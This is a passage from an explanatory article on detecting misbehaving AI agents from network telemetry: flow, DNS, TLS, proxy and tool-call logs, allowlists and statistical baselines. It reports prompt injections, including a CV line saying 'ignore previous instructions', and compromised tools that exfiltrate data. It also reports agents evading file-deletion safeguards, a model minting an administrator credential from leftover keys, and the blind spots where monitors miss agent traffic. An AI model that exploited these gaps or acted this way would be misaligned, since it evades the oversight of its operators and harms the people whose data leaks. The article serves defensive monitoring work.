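# Network traffic as a signal for detecting misbehaving AI agents

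## AI agents, their misbehaviour and the monitoring of networks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. Organisations use agents to write software, search the web, read email and operate other programs, and most of this work involves requests to other machines. A separate machine can record who contacted whom, when, how much data passed and, in some arrangements, what the data contained. These records are called network telemetry, and security teams have searched them for signs of human intruders for decades. They might also be used to detect when an agent is misbehaving, without relying on the agent's own account.

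An agent's account of its own actions may be unreliable. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI described the most common failures in deployed models as simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task. An agent that isn't being deceptive can also give a wrong account because somebody has tampered with the text it reads or the tools it uses.

### One task, from prompt to packets

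Suppose a user asks an agent to find a paper, fetch it and summarise it. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, while a program on the user's machine, called the harness, repeatedly calls the model and runs the tools it requests. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to open every network connection. The harness first sends the user's request to the model, which is known as a model call. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a tool, which here is a web search. The harness returns the search results in another model call, and the model replies with a second tool call to fetch a particular web address. The harness then downloads the paper, sends its text to the model and receives the summary.

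Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced a similar question-answering task in *ANT*, a dataset of recorded agent traffic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, performed the task using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Traffic came in bursts near the start of each step, and its pattern differed between steps. The search step produced mostly traffic to the model's provider, because Claude Code hands searches over to that provider. An observer watching for a visit to a search engine would therefore have been watching the wrong traffic. The fetch step also produced a lookup of the website's name and a download from the site.

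Computers send data in packets, small pieces that each carry a header with the sender's and the receiver's address. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the two addresses, the two port numbers (which identify a program on each machine) and the transport protocol. A flow record reduces a download of thousands of packets to its endpoints, times and byte counts. The observation point, or capture point, may be the agent's own machine, a gateway at the edge of the network or an intermediary between them. Even simple tasks can produce many flows, and the 1,014 question-answering runs that Li and colleagues collected average about 88 each.

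Before a machine can connect to a website by name, it must get the site's numeric address from the Domain Name System (DNS), a step called a DNS lookup. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for malicious tools, gives a two-line example in which a machine asks for api.example.com and receives the address 93.184.216.34 within the same second. An unencrypted lookup reveals the name of the destination even when all the traffic that follows is encrypted. The *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, therefore treats DNS as a possible indicator of malicious activity on a network.

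The data sent afterwards is usually encrypted, because most web traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS). Under the current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, only the two endpoints can read data sent over an established connection. Observers can still see the data's length, although the endpoints can add padding to obscure it. Someone monitoring the network during the paper task could therefore learn that the machine contacted a journal's website, downloaded a couple of megabytes and then sent a good deal of data to the model's provider, but could not read the text of the paper or the summary.

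A proxy is an intermediary that passes requests on, and a decrypting proxy can also read encrypted ones. The organisation installs a certificate on the monitored machine so that the machine accepts the proxy as the far end of its encrypted connection. The proxy decrypts each request, records it, encrypts it again and sends it to the real destination. Yuan and colleagues use a decrypting proxy and also record the raw packets.

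### Injection, drift, scheming and compromised tools

In a prompt injection, somebody plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows that text instead of its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without inherently distinguishing data from instructions. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness.

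AI agents can drift from their goals without being attacked. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions, and studies it with a simulated stock-trading job. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reused that simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told agents to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, then exposed them to news and stakeholder messages that favoured low emissions. The drift score runs from 0, when all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal, to 1, when none of it is. Over 30 steps the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models, all from 2025, stayed at or near zero. But some of the newer models continued GPT-4o-mini's drift when they took over from it midway and could see its history. Resisting drift in a test that starts from scratch is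 therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist it when continuing another agent's unfinished work.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developers or deployers intend. For example, a model is scheming if it deliberately does badly on a test because a high score would make its deployment less likely. An agent that openly ignores an instruction is misaligned but not scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They call these "scheming-related" because the count includes misalignment without concealment. The count also depends on what users noticed and chose to post, so it shows that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories but not how often.

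In all these cases the model itself chooses the wrong action, but an agent can also cause harm because one of its tools is compromised. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting models to outside software, and an attacker can hide code inside a tool that an agent installs. In the pure case, as Yuan and colleagues define it, the altered tool t has the same name, description and input format as the honest tool t₀ and returns the same output for every input x, so O(t, x) = O(t₀, x). But each time t runs, it also does something covert, such as sending data to the attacker. An altered tool for posting Slack messages, for example, would post each message correctly while also making a second connection to the attacker. No malicious text reaches the model, so a reviewer could read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and find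 nothing wrong.

### Signatures and anomalies

Intrusion detection systems search network or computer records for attacks, mainly in two ways. Signature detection looks for known bad patterns, such as a connection to an address that criminals have used before. It can precisely identify a previously studied attack but is of little use against a new one. Anomaly detection looks for deviations from a model of "good" traffic, according to LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system*. The statistical description of normal traffic is called a baseline, and comparing traffic with it can expose a new attack, as long as the attack looks unusual.

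That proviso dates from the origin of the method. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which is based on the hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system. Her model uses audit records, which list who acted, the action, its object, any error, the resources used and the time. It builds a profile of each user's habits from these records and reports departures from the profile. The model does not depend on a particular computer, weakness or type of attack, and many later systems followed it.

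One of Denning's tests computes the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as the data a user sends per session, from past sessions. It then flags any new session that lies more than d standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value drawn from the same distribution falls outside that range with probability at most 1/d², whatever the shape of the distribution. With d = 4, the bound is 1/16, or about 6%. If an agent uploads an average of 2 megabytes per task with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test with d = 4 flags any task that uploads more than 4 megabytes.

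The arithmetic measures how rare an event is, and treating rare events as malicious relies on Denning's hypothesis. That hypothesis was plausible for a clerk who ran the same few programs every day, but it is less plausible for a general-purpose agent, which may compare laptop prices in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon, visiting new sites each time. An agent confined to one narrow job is more like the clerk. Official guidance is of limited help because NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) long predates such agents. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

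### Counting hits and false alarms

Whatever its method, a detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses misbehaviour, and it raises alarms over innocent work. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing traffic classifiers on 209 recorded agent runs, of which 20 were malicious. One of the better performers was Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network originally built to work out which website somebody is visiting from the pattern of encrypted packets. Its published rates correspond to these counts:

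| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Benign runs | 2 | 187 | 189 |
| Total | 19 | 190 | 209 |

Recall, the share of misbehaving cases that the detector flags, is 85% (17 of 20). The false positive rate, the share of benign cases that it flags, is 1.1% (2 of 189). Precision, the share of flagged cases that are misbehaviour, is 89% (17 of 19).

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about all 189 benign runs and so score 90.4%. FlowLens, another of the classifiers, scored 92.3% but caught only 4 of the 20 malicious runs. Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misbehaviour, which was almost one in ten in this test. Where misbehaviour is much rarer, the same recall and false positive rate give a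 far lower precision.

The sample is also small, so one more missed run would lower recall by five points. In this dataset, "malicious" agents were those carrying out abusive tasks that the prompt had given them, such as attacking a website. The table therefore measures the detection of misuse, which may not look like the behaviour of an agent that has drifted or been hijacked by an injection.

### The case for the signal and the case against it

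Network telemetry is useful mainly because it can be recorded where the agent cannot alter it. An agent can give a false account in its final report, and an agent that controls its own machine might alter the logs there, but it cannot edit the records of a gateway to which it has no access. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists monitoring for anomalous behaviour among the infrastructure-level controls available to organisations that deploy agents. The advantage depends on where the recording takes place. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unsanctioned agents on company computers, notes that a monitor on the user's machine cannot see into agents that run in virtual machines, in containers or entirely in the cloud.

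Many harms require a network connection. Yuan and colleagues argue that a malicious tool must eventually act to achieve its goal, and that probing a network, stealing data or signalling to an attacker all generate traffic. In their tests, scanners that read tool descriptions and monitors that read inputs and outputs missed nearly all the altered tools, but network records exposed them. But they chose only attacks with visible network effects, so the result cannot show what share of real compromises would leave such traces.

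Many prompt injections also depend on a network connection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing a source, which is some way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The sink is often the ability to send information to a third party. In one attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email posing as routine office business told the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside address. It worked half the time in testing. However persuasive the email was, the stolen details still had to leave over some connection. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to hone an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal it in its early stages.

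However, network traffic does not directly show what an agent intends. In tests by Li and colleagues, four of the classifiers caught nearly every run in which an agent attacked a website, which involves many scans and odd requests. They caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Encryption hid the code, and the traffic that could still be observed looked much like that of ordinary programming. Some other classifiers did relatively well on all three tasks, so the timing and size of packets do provide some evidence of such activity, though it is weak.

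Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a comparable gap in logs of tool calls. Zavrak scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random benign one. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that had only the tool names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the responses reached about 0.64, while those that also had the content of the arguments and responses exceeded 0.89. Most of the attacks in the data altered that content, which is why Zavrak thinks the analogy with ordinary network intrusion detection fails. A decrypting proxy would recover some of the missing content, but it would also read everything else the agent sends.

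Other harms can occur without any unusual network connection. The model that approves the wrong CV exchanges the same kind of traffic with its provider as one that rejects it. A trading agent that drifts can place its orders through the usual broker, and a model that deliberately fails a test sends its wrong answers to the same place it would send right ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files and that important files were lost. Deleting a file on the local disk need not generate any network traffic. A compromised tool can also escape notice if it runs on someone else's server, because its malicious connections start there and never cross the network the defender is watching.

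## Where an agent's traffic is recorded and how it is tied to a task

Where defenders record an agent's traffic determines what they can learn from it. Suppose an agent on a machine at 10.0.0.7 downloads a paper from papers.example.org. The made-up records below describe that download at five capture points, from least to most revealing.

```
Flow record        14:02:11  10.0.0.7:51544 > 192.0.2.80:443  TCP  3 kB out, 2.1 MB in
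DNS log            14:02:11  10.0.0.7 asked for papers.example.org; answer 192.0.2.80
TLS handshake      14:02:11  10.0.0.7 > 192.0.2.80  server name papers.example.org
Decrypting proxy   14:02:11  GET papers.example.org/2026/drift.pdf  status 200  2.1 MB
Tool-call gateway  14:02:10  agent 3, task 118, web_fetch(".../2026/drift.pdf"), success
```

### From flow records to tool calls

A flow record contains a connection's addresses, ports, protocol, time and byte counts. Firewalls log much the same information, plus how they handled each connection. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems that do security work, describes a firewall log entry that also contains the rule applied, the action taken and the fields for network address translation (NAT). NAT lets many machines share one public address,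 so an analyst may need those fields to work out which machine behind the firewall made a connection. Neither record includes the site's name. An analyst can see that 2.1 megabytes came from 192.0.2.80, but that address could belong to a journal or to a content-delivery network that serves thousands of unrelated sites.

A DNS log shows which domain name a machine looked up, but not whether the machine then connected to it. Machines also cache the answers, so ten fetches from one site may produce a single lookup. If a program sends encrypted lookups to an outside resolver, they don't appear in the organisation's own DNS log.

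The TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection, usually includes the server's name in readable form. A network sensor can therefore log the name with the connection instead of matching the connection to a separate DNS lookup. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that the handshake also gives a rough fingerprint of the software library that opened the connection. The client supplies the server name, so a compromised program could supply a misleading one.

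For each web request, a decrypting proxy records the method (GET for a download, POST for most uploads), the path, the status code and, if the operator keeps them, the full contents. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025), a draft standard that expired in June 2026, gives an example from a company's proxy logs. Cursor, an AI code editor, made five uploads in about five seconds, totalling 57,324 bytes, to an address whose path ended in "fsuploadfile". The path and sizes suggest that the editor was sending source code to its provider. The company's data-loss software, which looks for conventional file transfers, raised no alert. Encryption hides the path of a web request, so an observer without the keys would have seen only the server's name, the times and the sizes. Iqbal nevertheless presents the example as evidence that monitors need not decrypt traffic.

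A tool-call gateway sits between the agent and its tools and logs each request as the model made it. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, covers several products that intercept tool traffic this way. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform for agents with typical log fields. These are the tool's name, its arguments and whether the call succeeded, and, for web access, the host, the status and whether the host was on the allowlist. Iqbal's draft adds the user, agent, session and volume of data.

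The tool-call log is the easiest to interpret, but it records the request and not everything that happens afterwards. If a compromised Slack tool posts a message and also contacts an attacker, the gateway logs only the message. Shell commands cause a similar problem, because one command can start a program that makes many connections. For this reason, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in their paper on *AgentSight*, a monitoring tool for agents, that logging inside the agent's own software is easy to bypass.

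| Capture point | Fields recorded | What stays hidden | Who could tamper with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow record | Addresses, ports, protocol, times, byte counts | Site name, request, contents | Whoever controls the gateway, or the agent's machine if the recording happens there |
| DNS log | Machine asking, name, answer, time | Whether a connection followed, its size and contents | Whoever controls the resolver |
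| TLS handshake | Server name, protocol version, client fingerprint | Path, request, contents | Whoever controls the sensor; the client can also send a misleading name |
| Decrypting proxy | Method, host, path, status, size, optionally contents | The tool call behind the request; traffic that avoids the proxy | Whoever controls the proxy or the machine it runs on |
| Tool-call gateway | Agent, task, tool, arguments, result | Anything the tool does beyond the call | Whoever controls the gateway, or the agent if its own software sends the log |

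The last column often depends more on where the recorder runs than on its type. Yuan and colleagues run their decrypting proxy on the agent's own machine and assume that the attacker cannot modify the operating system or the proxy. *BekchiAI*'s events come from a software kit inside the agent, so a compromised agent might withhold or falsify them. NIST's *Risk and Compliance Management*, a chapter of its guide to monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic, warns that sophisticated attackers often begin by disabling or evading the security tools on a machine. It recommends using network analysis alongside those tools, because a monitor that relies on a compromised machine's reports may miss the compromise.

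### Tying a connection to one agent, task and tool call

Flow records, DNS logs and TLS handshakes identify the machine that opened a connection, but that machine may run several agents as well as a browser and a software updater. Attribution means working out which agent opened the connection, for which task, and which tool call caused it.

One method is to give each task a separate network. Linux can place a group of processes in a network namespace with its own interfaces and addresses, so that all traffic recorded there belongs to that group. Li and colleagues ran each task in its own namespace while recording the ANT dataset, then assigned packets to steps of the task by matching their timestamps to the agent's session log. The namespace is strong evidence of which task a packet belongs to. Timestamps are weaker evidence of the step, because when a download continues from one step into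 the next, this method assigns its later packets to the wrong step.

If agents that share a machine must each log in to the proxy with their own key, the proxy can record which agent made each request. The gateway can do the same for tool calls, and can add a task number if the harness passes one along. Tying traffic to a task is harder when agents delegate work to one another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents, each of which logs its own model calls and tool calls as timed steps. Following one request through the system means joining the logs of every agent it reached, which would be easier if the agents passed a shared identifier along with the request.

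A sensor on the machine can log which process opened a connection. On Windows, Microsoft's Sysmon records when processes start, what network connections they open and, if an administrator enables it, what DNS lookups they make. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents a scanner that reads the operating system's table of open connections; it did not test Sysmon. The table lists the process and the remote address but not the domain name, so the scanner looks for the name in the machine's DNS cache or checks whether the address lies in a range reserved for one AI provider.

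Provider names stayed in the cache only briefly. *Detecting Shadow AI* ran synthetic agents that each held a connection open to one of four providers behind shared content-delivery networks, with three runs per provider, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. All twelve agents stayed connected, but only 168 of the 288 scans identified the provider, and none did after 295 seconds. OpenAI's name lasted 55 seconds in one run, ten in another and zero in the third. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection to OpenAI open all day, but a sensor that logs each lookup as it happens could still have the name. A reserved address range, such as the one Anthropic publishes, does not expire as cached names do.

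The study also shows why the pattern of connections is poor evidence that an agent made them. It compared agents with "behavioural twins", scripts that ran the same commands and connected with the same timing but contacted an ordinary service, such as a software package index, instead of a language model. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged all three twins. The scanner, which also checks which service is contacted, flagged none of them and detected all 12 test agents in most runs. The researchers had corrected the scanner after seeing some of these tests, and they used only one computer, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work on other machines. The comparison with the twins is more informative, because any rule that ignores the destination must treat an agent and its twin alike.

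Knowing which process opened a connection doesn't explain why it did so. The same researchers ran into this problem when they used an AI coding agent to run their tests. The scanner attributed a test's tool server to the coding agent. The agent had launched the server, so the process history was correct, but it didn't link the server to the test.

Zheng and colleagues try to link an agent's actions to the model's instructions. Their sensor runs on the agent's machine and reads model calls just before encryption and just after decryption. It also records which programs start and what connections they open. It then links an action to a model reply using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the action's arguments match text in the reply. In the paper fetch, a connection to papers.example.org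 just after a reply containing that address would be easy to match. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send a system file to an outside server. Zheng and colleagues traced the chain from the page to the upload, reducing 521 events to 37.

Timing and process ancestry cannot tie traffic to a task when the agent sets up something that runs later. For example, a hijacked agent might create a scheduled job that contacts an attacker an hour later. The system's scheduler starts the job, so the job's process does not descend from the agent, and its connection comes long after the model's reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching labels inside the operating system. Each new prompt gets a number, which passes to the processes the agent starts, the files those processes write, any program that later opens or runs those files, and that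 program's connections. In the paper's test of a scheduled job, the labels connected the later traffic to the model interaction that had created the job.

The overhead was modest, with tasks taking 4.5% to 8% longer. But Bao and colleagues tested only two cases of this kind and have not measured how often the labels are wrong. A label might spread to unrelated programs that read the same file, or disappear where the sensor doesn't track the data.

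When agents share an address, attribution fails at the first step because the record can't identify which agent is responsible for the traffic. Detection also becomes less sensitive. The agent in the earlier example uploads an average of 2 megabytes per task with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an alarm set four standard deviations above the average goes off above 4 megabytes. If ten such agents share an address and work independently on one task each, their combined uploads average 20 megabytes with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, which puts the alarm at about 26.3 megabytes. If nine of them upload the average 2 megabytes each, the tenth can upload about 8.3 megabytes without triggering the alarm.

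A shared credential causes a similar problem in the proxy's log, which then identifies only a key that any of several agents may have used. Revoking the key would also stop all of them. Separate credentials help only while agents cannot obtain one another's. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, a model used key material left behind by earlier agent activity to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

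### What each placement misses

Some of an agent's work happens on machines the defender doesn't control, such as remote tool servers or the model provider's search system. The defender can record the call to such a machine but not the connections that machine then makes. A decrypting proxy may recover the search terms if the provider includes them in its reply, but it can't show whether the reply is a complete record of the search.

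Traffic may also stay inside the organisation and never reach the gateway at its edge, so an agent that copies a customer database from one internal server to another might leave no record there. TLS 1.3 has made it harder to record traffic between internal services. Under some older configurations, a monitor with the server's private key could decrypt a copy of the traffic. This no longer works because TLS 1.3 uses fresh keys for every connection. NIST considers putting proxies between all the layers of an application, but notes that they add cost, delay and points of failure, and that some secure subnets and virtual environments cannot accommodate them. The alternative is to store the keys of individual connections and share them with the monitor.

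Traffic that stays inside a single machine is even harder to observe from the network. An agent that uses a language model on its own computer can call the model without sending anything outside. Sensors on the host can also miss agents that run in a virtual machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* ran an agent in Windows' built-in Linux virtual machine, and none of its detectors found it. A sensor inside the virtual machine or a gateway outside the computer would have a better chance of detecting such an agent.

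QUIC, a newer protocol, carries encrypted web traffic over UDP instead of TCP, the older transport that many proxies expect. Some applications use QUIC, so their traffic bypasses the proxy even when nobody is trying to hide it. Yuan and colleagues block UDP traffic on port 443, which QUIC usually uses, during recording so that requests stay on a route their proxy can decrypt. An organisation that installs a proxy without this block may mistake a gap in its log for inactivity.

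Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an IETF standard published in 2026, encrypts the server's real name in the handshake and sends a readable public name that many sites can share. A sensor watching the paper fetch might then log only the name of the company that hosts papers.example.org. ECH gives little privacy unless the DNS lookup is also encrypted, so the organisation's DNS log may still contain the real name. If the organisation manages the agent's machine, it can also turn ECH off or decrypt the connection. Otherwise, it has fewer options.

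Even a readable destination name can be uninformative. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes aggregators that resell hundreds of models through one service, and relays that offer a provider's models under an unrelated name. When the researchers wrote an unlisted relay into an agent's code, their scanner missed the agent. AI features inside approved applications are also hard to identify because their traffic goes to a destination the organisation already trusts. Iqbal estimates that 30–40% of AI traffic is of this kind, but the only data set the draft describes covers 525 sessions at one company over 28 minutes, so the estimate may not hold elsewhere.

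### The security cost of decryption

A decrypting proxy reduces several of these blind spots, but it also gathers the decrypted traffic in one place. An agent's requests may contain passwords, access keys, customer records and source code, as well as prompts. Someone who breaks into the proxy gets the traffic of every agent behind it, rather than only the traffic of a single site such as the journal's. They might also be able to change requests and replies in transit, and so give an agent new instructions.

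The proxy also takes over a security check from the agent's machine. Normally a client examines the website's certificate and refuses to connect if it is invalid. Behind a decrypting proxy, the client receives only the proxy's certificate and has to rely on the proxy to examine the real one. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that some products do this badly and that every system behind such a product is potentially affected. The National Security Agency issued advice on managing the risks of decryption, which CISA recommended to administrators in *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019).

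Other ways of reading the traffic also carry risks, but in different places. If an organisation stores connection keys for its monitors, anyone who obtains them can read the traffic and, according to NIST, can also impersonate the machines at either end by altering or injecting data. NIST therefore advises sharing keys this way only within data centres and tightly limiting access to them. Zheng's and Bao's sensors need neither a proxy nor stored keys, but they still copy readable model calls into a log. Both systems then use a second language model to analyse the trace, so a secret in the trace may reach that model too.

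Recording less limits the damage if an intruder steals the records. The scanner in *Detecting Shadow AI* records that an access key exists without storing its value, keeps only the host part of web addresses found in settings, and masks passwords in commands. A proxy could likewise log the method, host, size and status of each request and discard the contents, but those contents made a large difference to the detectors in Zavrak's tests. An organisation could instead keep full contents for a few days and only for agents that handle untrusted material. This would leave less for an intruder to steal, though an investigator who learned of an attack a month later would also have less to examine.

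## Allowlists, rules and models of normal traffic

An organisation that has just deployed an agent has no recordings of that agent misbehaving, so it cannot train a detector on them. It can still compare the agent's traffic with a list of approved destinations, patterns from earlier attacks, or the agent's usual traffic.

### Denied requests as evidence

An allowlist is mainly a way to prevent harm. A gateway forwards requests to approved destinations and denies all others. The allowlist is also a detector, because a denied request shows that the agent, or software acting for it, tried something the list's author had not planned for. Writing the list requires no statistics or knowledge of attacks, but it does require knowing in advance what the agent's job involves.

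Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, gives an example from Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and hosting agents. An invoice agent looks up vendors and checks payment records, for which it needs only two services. Then a document includes an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library follows an address nobody expected. A check inside the agent's code would cover only the requests that pass through that code, so Foundry attaches the policy to the hosted agent instead. In shortened form, Imam's policy looks like this:

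```
mode            Audit
default action  Deny
allow-finance   finance.contoso.example   Allow
allow-vendors   vendors.contoso.example   Allow
```

In Audit mode, operators can see which destinations the agent uses while its requests still go through. In Enforced mode, Foundry denies every request that matches no rule, except for connections the platform needs. Imam suggests testing the policy with one request that should succeed and one that should fail. In September 2026, the feature was still a preview and not intended for production. Other products work similarly. For example, the gateway described in Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* can log what a policy would have done, which it calls "dry-run" decisions.

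A hijacked agent could send data out during a trial in Audit mode, and an operator who builds the allowlist from whatever the agent contacted might approve the attacker's server too.

An operator can only investigate denials that the system records. Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to isolated environments on its Azure cloud, describes a log that gives the time and host of each allowed or denied request. The guide's scripts can also retrieve the method and path. The log depends on how much traffic the proxy inspects. With inspection set to "Full", the system can deny by default and blocks most non-web traffic. Traffic bypasses both the proxy and the policy if inspection is set to "None".

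*Silent Egress* (2026) tested an allowlist of four domains against prompt injections that told an agent to leak data. The agent attempted the leak in every run, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. An operator could therefore have found every hijacked run by reading the denials. With only warnings added to the agent's instructions, two-thirds of the runs still leaked data. *Silent Egress* cautions that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better than the fixed attacks it used.

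Denials also occur when nothing is wrong. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that denies tool calls when they appear to move data where it should not go. The defence issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's content, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied a configured rule. The defence's rules concern data, but destination lists have the same problem when a website redirects a download to a new host or a library checks for updates. A single denial is therefore weak evidence of misbehaviour. Repeated denials for a destination unrelated to the task would be stronger evidence.

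An agent can also misbehave while contacting only domains on the allowlist. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid*, the announcement of a network security product for agents, points out that an approved domain may host both services the agent needs and services it should not use. Rules about paths and methods help, but the gateway can apply them only if it can read the request. The allowlist also needs to cover every route out. A post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a proxy for agents with firewall rules that drop all traffic that does not go through it.

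An allowlist suits the invoice agent because it only needs to reach two destinations. For a research agent that may need any journal in the world, a short list would block legitimate requests all day, and a list broad enough to avoid this would rarely detect anything.

### Signature rules

Unlike an allowlist, which describes permitted behaviour, a signature describes a known kind of attack. One common signature detects port sweeps, in which a machine tries many ports or many machines to find out which ones answer. A rule might raise an alert when one machine tries more than 100 different combinations of address and port within a minute. Flow records contain all the data required to apply this rule. Another common rule checks DNS lookups against a list of domains that criminals have used.

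A third rule looks for regular call-backs, because malicious software often contacts its controller at fixed intervals. The defender takes the gaps between connections to one destination and divides their standard deviation by their mean. Gaps of 59, 61, 60, 60 and 60 seconds give about 0.01, while gaps of 5, 90, 20, 200 and 35 seconds give about 1. The rule could flag any destination with a ratio below 0.1 over a long enough period.

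These rules assume that innocent software rarely behaves in the ways they flag. That assumption is less reliable for agents, because an agent that checks an inbox every five minutes is as regular as malware, and one whose job is to list the live servers on a network has to sweep it. Signatures written for earlier software may not match agents' tools at all. Suricata, a widely used signature engine, missed nearly all the altered tools in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

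Rules that detect automation by looking for inhumanly fast requests would tend to miss AI agents, which can be slower than people. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared 72 website visits by people, 432 by conventional bots and 216 by agents, all doing the same three tasks. The median gap between requests was about 0.4 seconds for bots, 0.6 seconds for people and 3.2 seconds for agents. Agents probably pause because they must wait for the model to choose the next step.

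A signature can also reveal an agent that nobody registered. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a rule that fires when a process looks up a language-model provider and then starts a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The rule could catch even a short-lived agent if it used events from Sysmon. But it detects agents whether or not they are misbehaving, so an approved coding agent would trigger it constantly.

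### Scoring departures from a baseline

A baseline replaces the fixed rule with a measure of how unusual traffic is for a particular agent. *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, advises collecting baselines for each group of cooperating agents before turning on alerts, because detection without them gives too many false alarms or misses real problems. It also recommends Amazon's GuardDuty, which can flag an agent that calls a service it has never used before.

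One simple score measures the surprise of a destination. Suppose an agent has made N requests to K different domains, of which n_d went to domain d. The defender can estimate the probability that the next request goes to d as

p(d) = (n_d + 1) / (N + K + 1)

and score the request as −log₂ p(d), measured in bits. For a domain the agent has never contacted, n_d is zero, and the added 1 stops the estimated probability from being zero too. If the invoice agent has made 1,000 requests, the scores are:

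| Destination | Past requests | Estimated probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance service | 600 | 0.599 | 0.7 bits |
| Vendor service | 390 | 0.389 | 1.4 bits |
| Status page | 10 | 0.011 | 6.5 bits |
| Any new domain | 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

Upload volume can be scored on the same scale. If only 2 of the 1,000 past requests uploaded as much data as the latest one, the estimated probability of an upload that large is (2 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.003, which gives 8.4 bits. A request to a new domain with an upload of that size would score about 18 bits. Adding the scores treats destination and volume as independent, which they often aren't. For example, a new domain might be a file store, where large uploads are normal.

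Other scores compare whole periods instead of single requests. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of an agent's stability with 12 components. One is a chi-squared statistic for how often the agent uses each tool in successive windows of time. The same calculation works for destinations. Suppose an agent normally sends 60% of its requests to one site, 30% to a second and 10% to a third, but in the latest 100 requests the numbers are 45, 30 and 25. The statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

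15²/60 + 0²/30 + 15²/10 = 3.75 + 0 + 22.5 = 26.25

If the requests were independent and the agent had not changed, a value above 9.2 would occur by chance only 1% of the time. But agents often send requests in bursts, so values this large occur by chance more often than that. A defender would do better to set the threshold from the agent's own past windows.

### Slow change and the cumulative-sum test

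A gradual change can escape any test that looks at one hour or one task at a time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up small excesses until they become significant. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies the test to the text of prompts, explains that it suits sustained shifts rather than brief spikes. For network traffic, let x_t be the number of new domains that an agent contacts in hour t, and m the normal average. The test keeps a running total

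S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The slack k is an excess that the test ignores each hour. The total cannot fall below zero, so a quiet week does not build up credit that would hide a later increase.

Suppose an agent normally contacts 3 new domains an hour, and the defender sets k = 1 and h = 8. The total then grows only when the agent contacts more than 4 new domains in an hour, and it usually stays near zero. If the rate rises to 5 an hour, the total gains 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 an hour on average, so the alarm comes after about 8 hours on average. One possible run looks like this:

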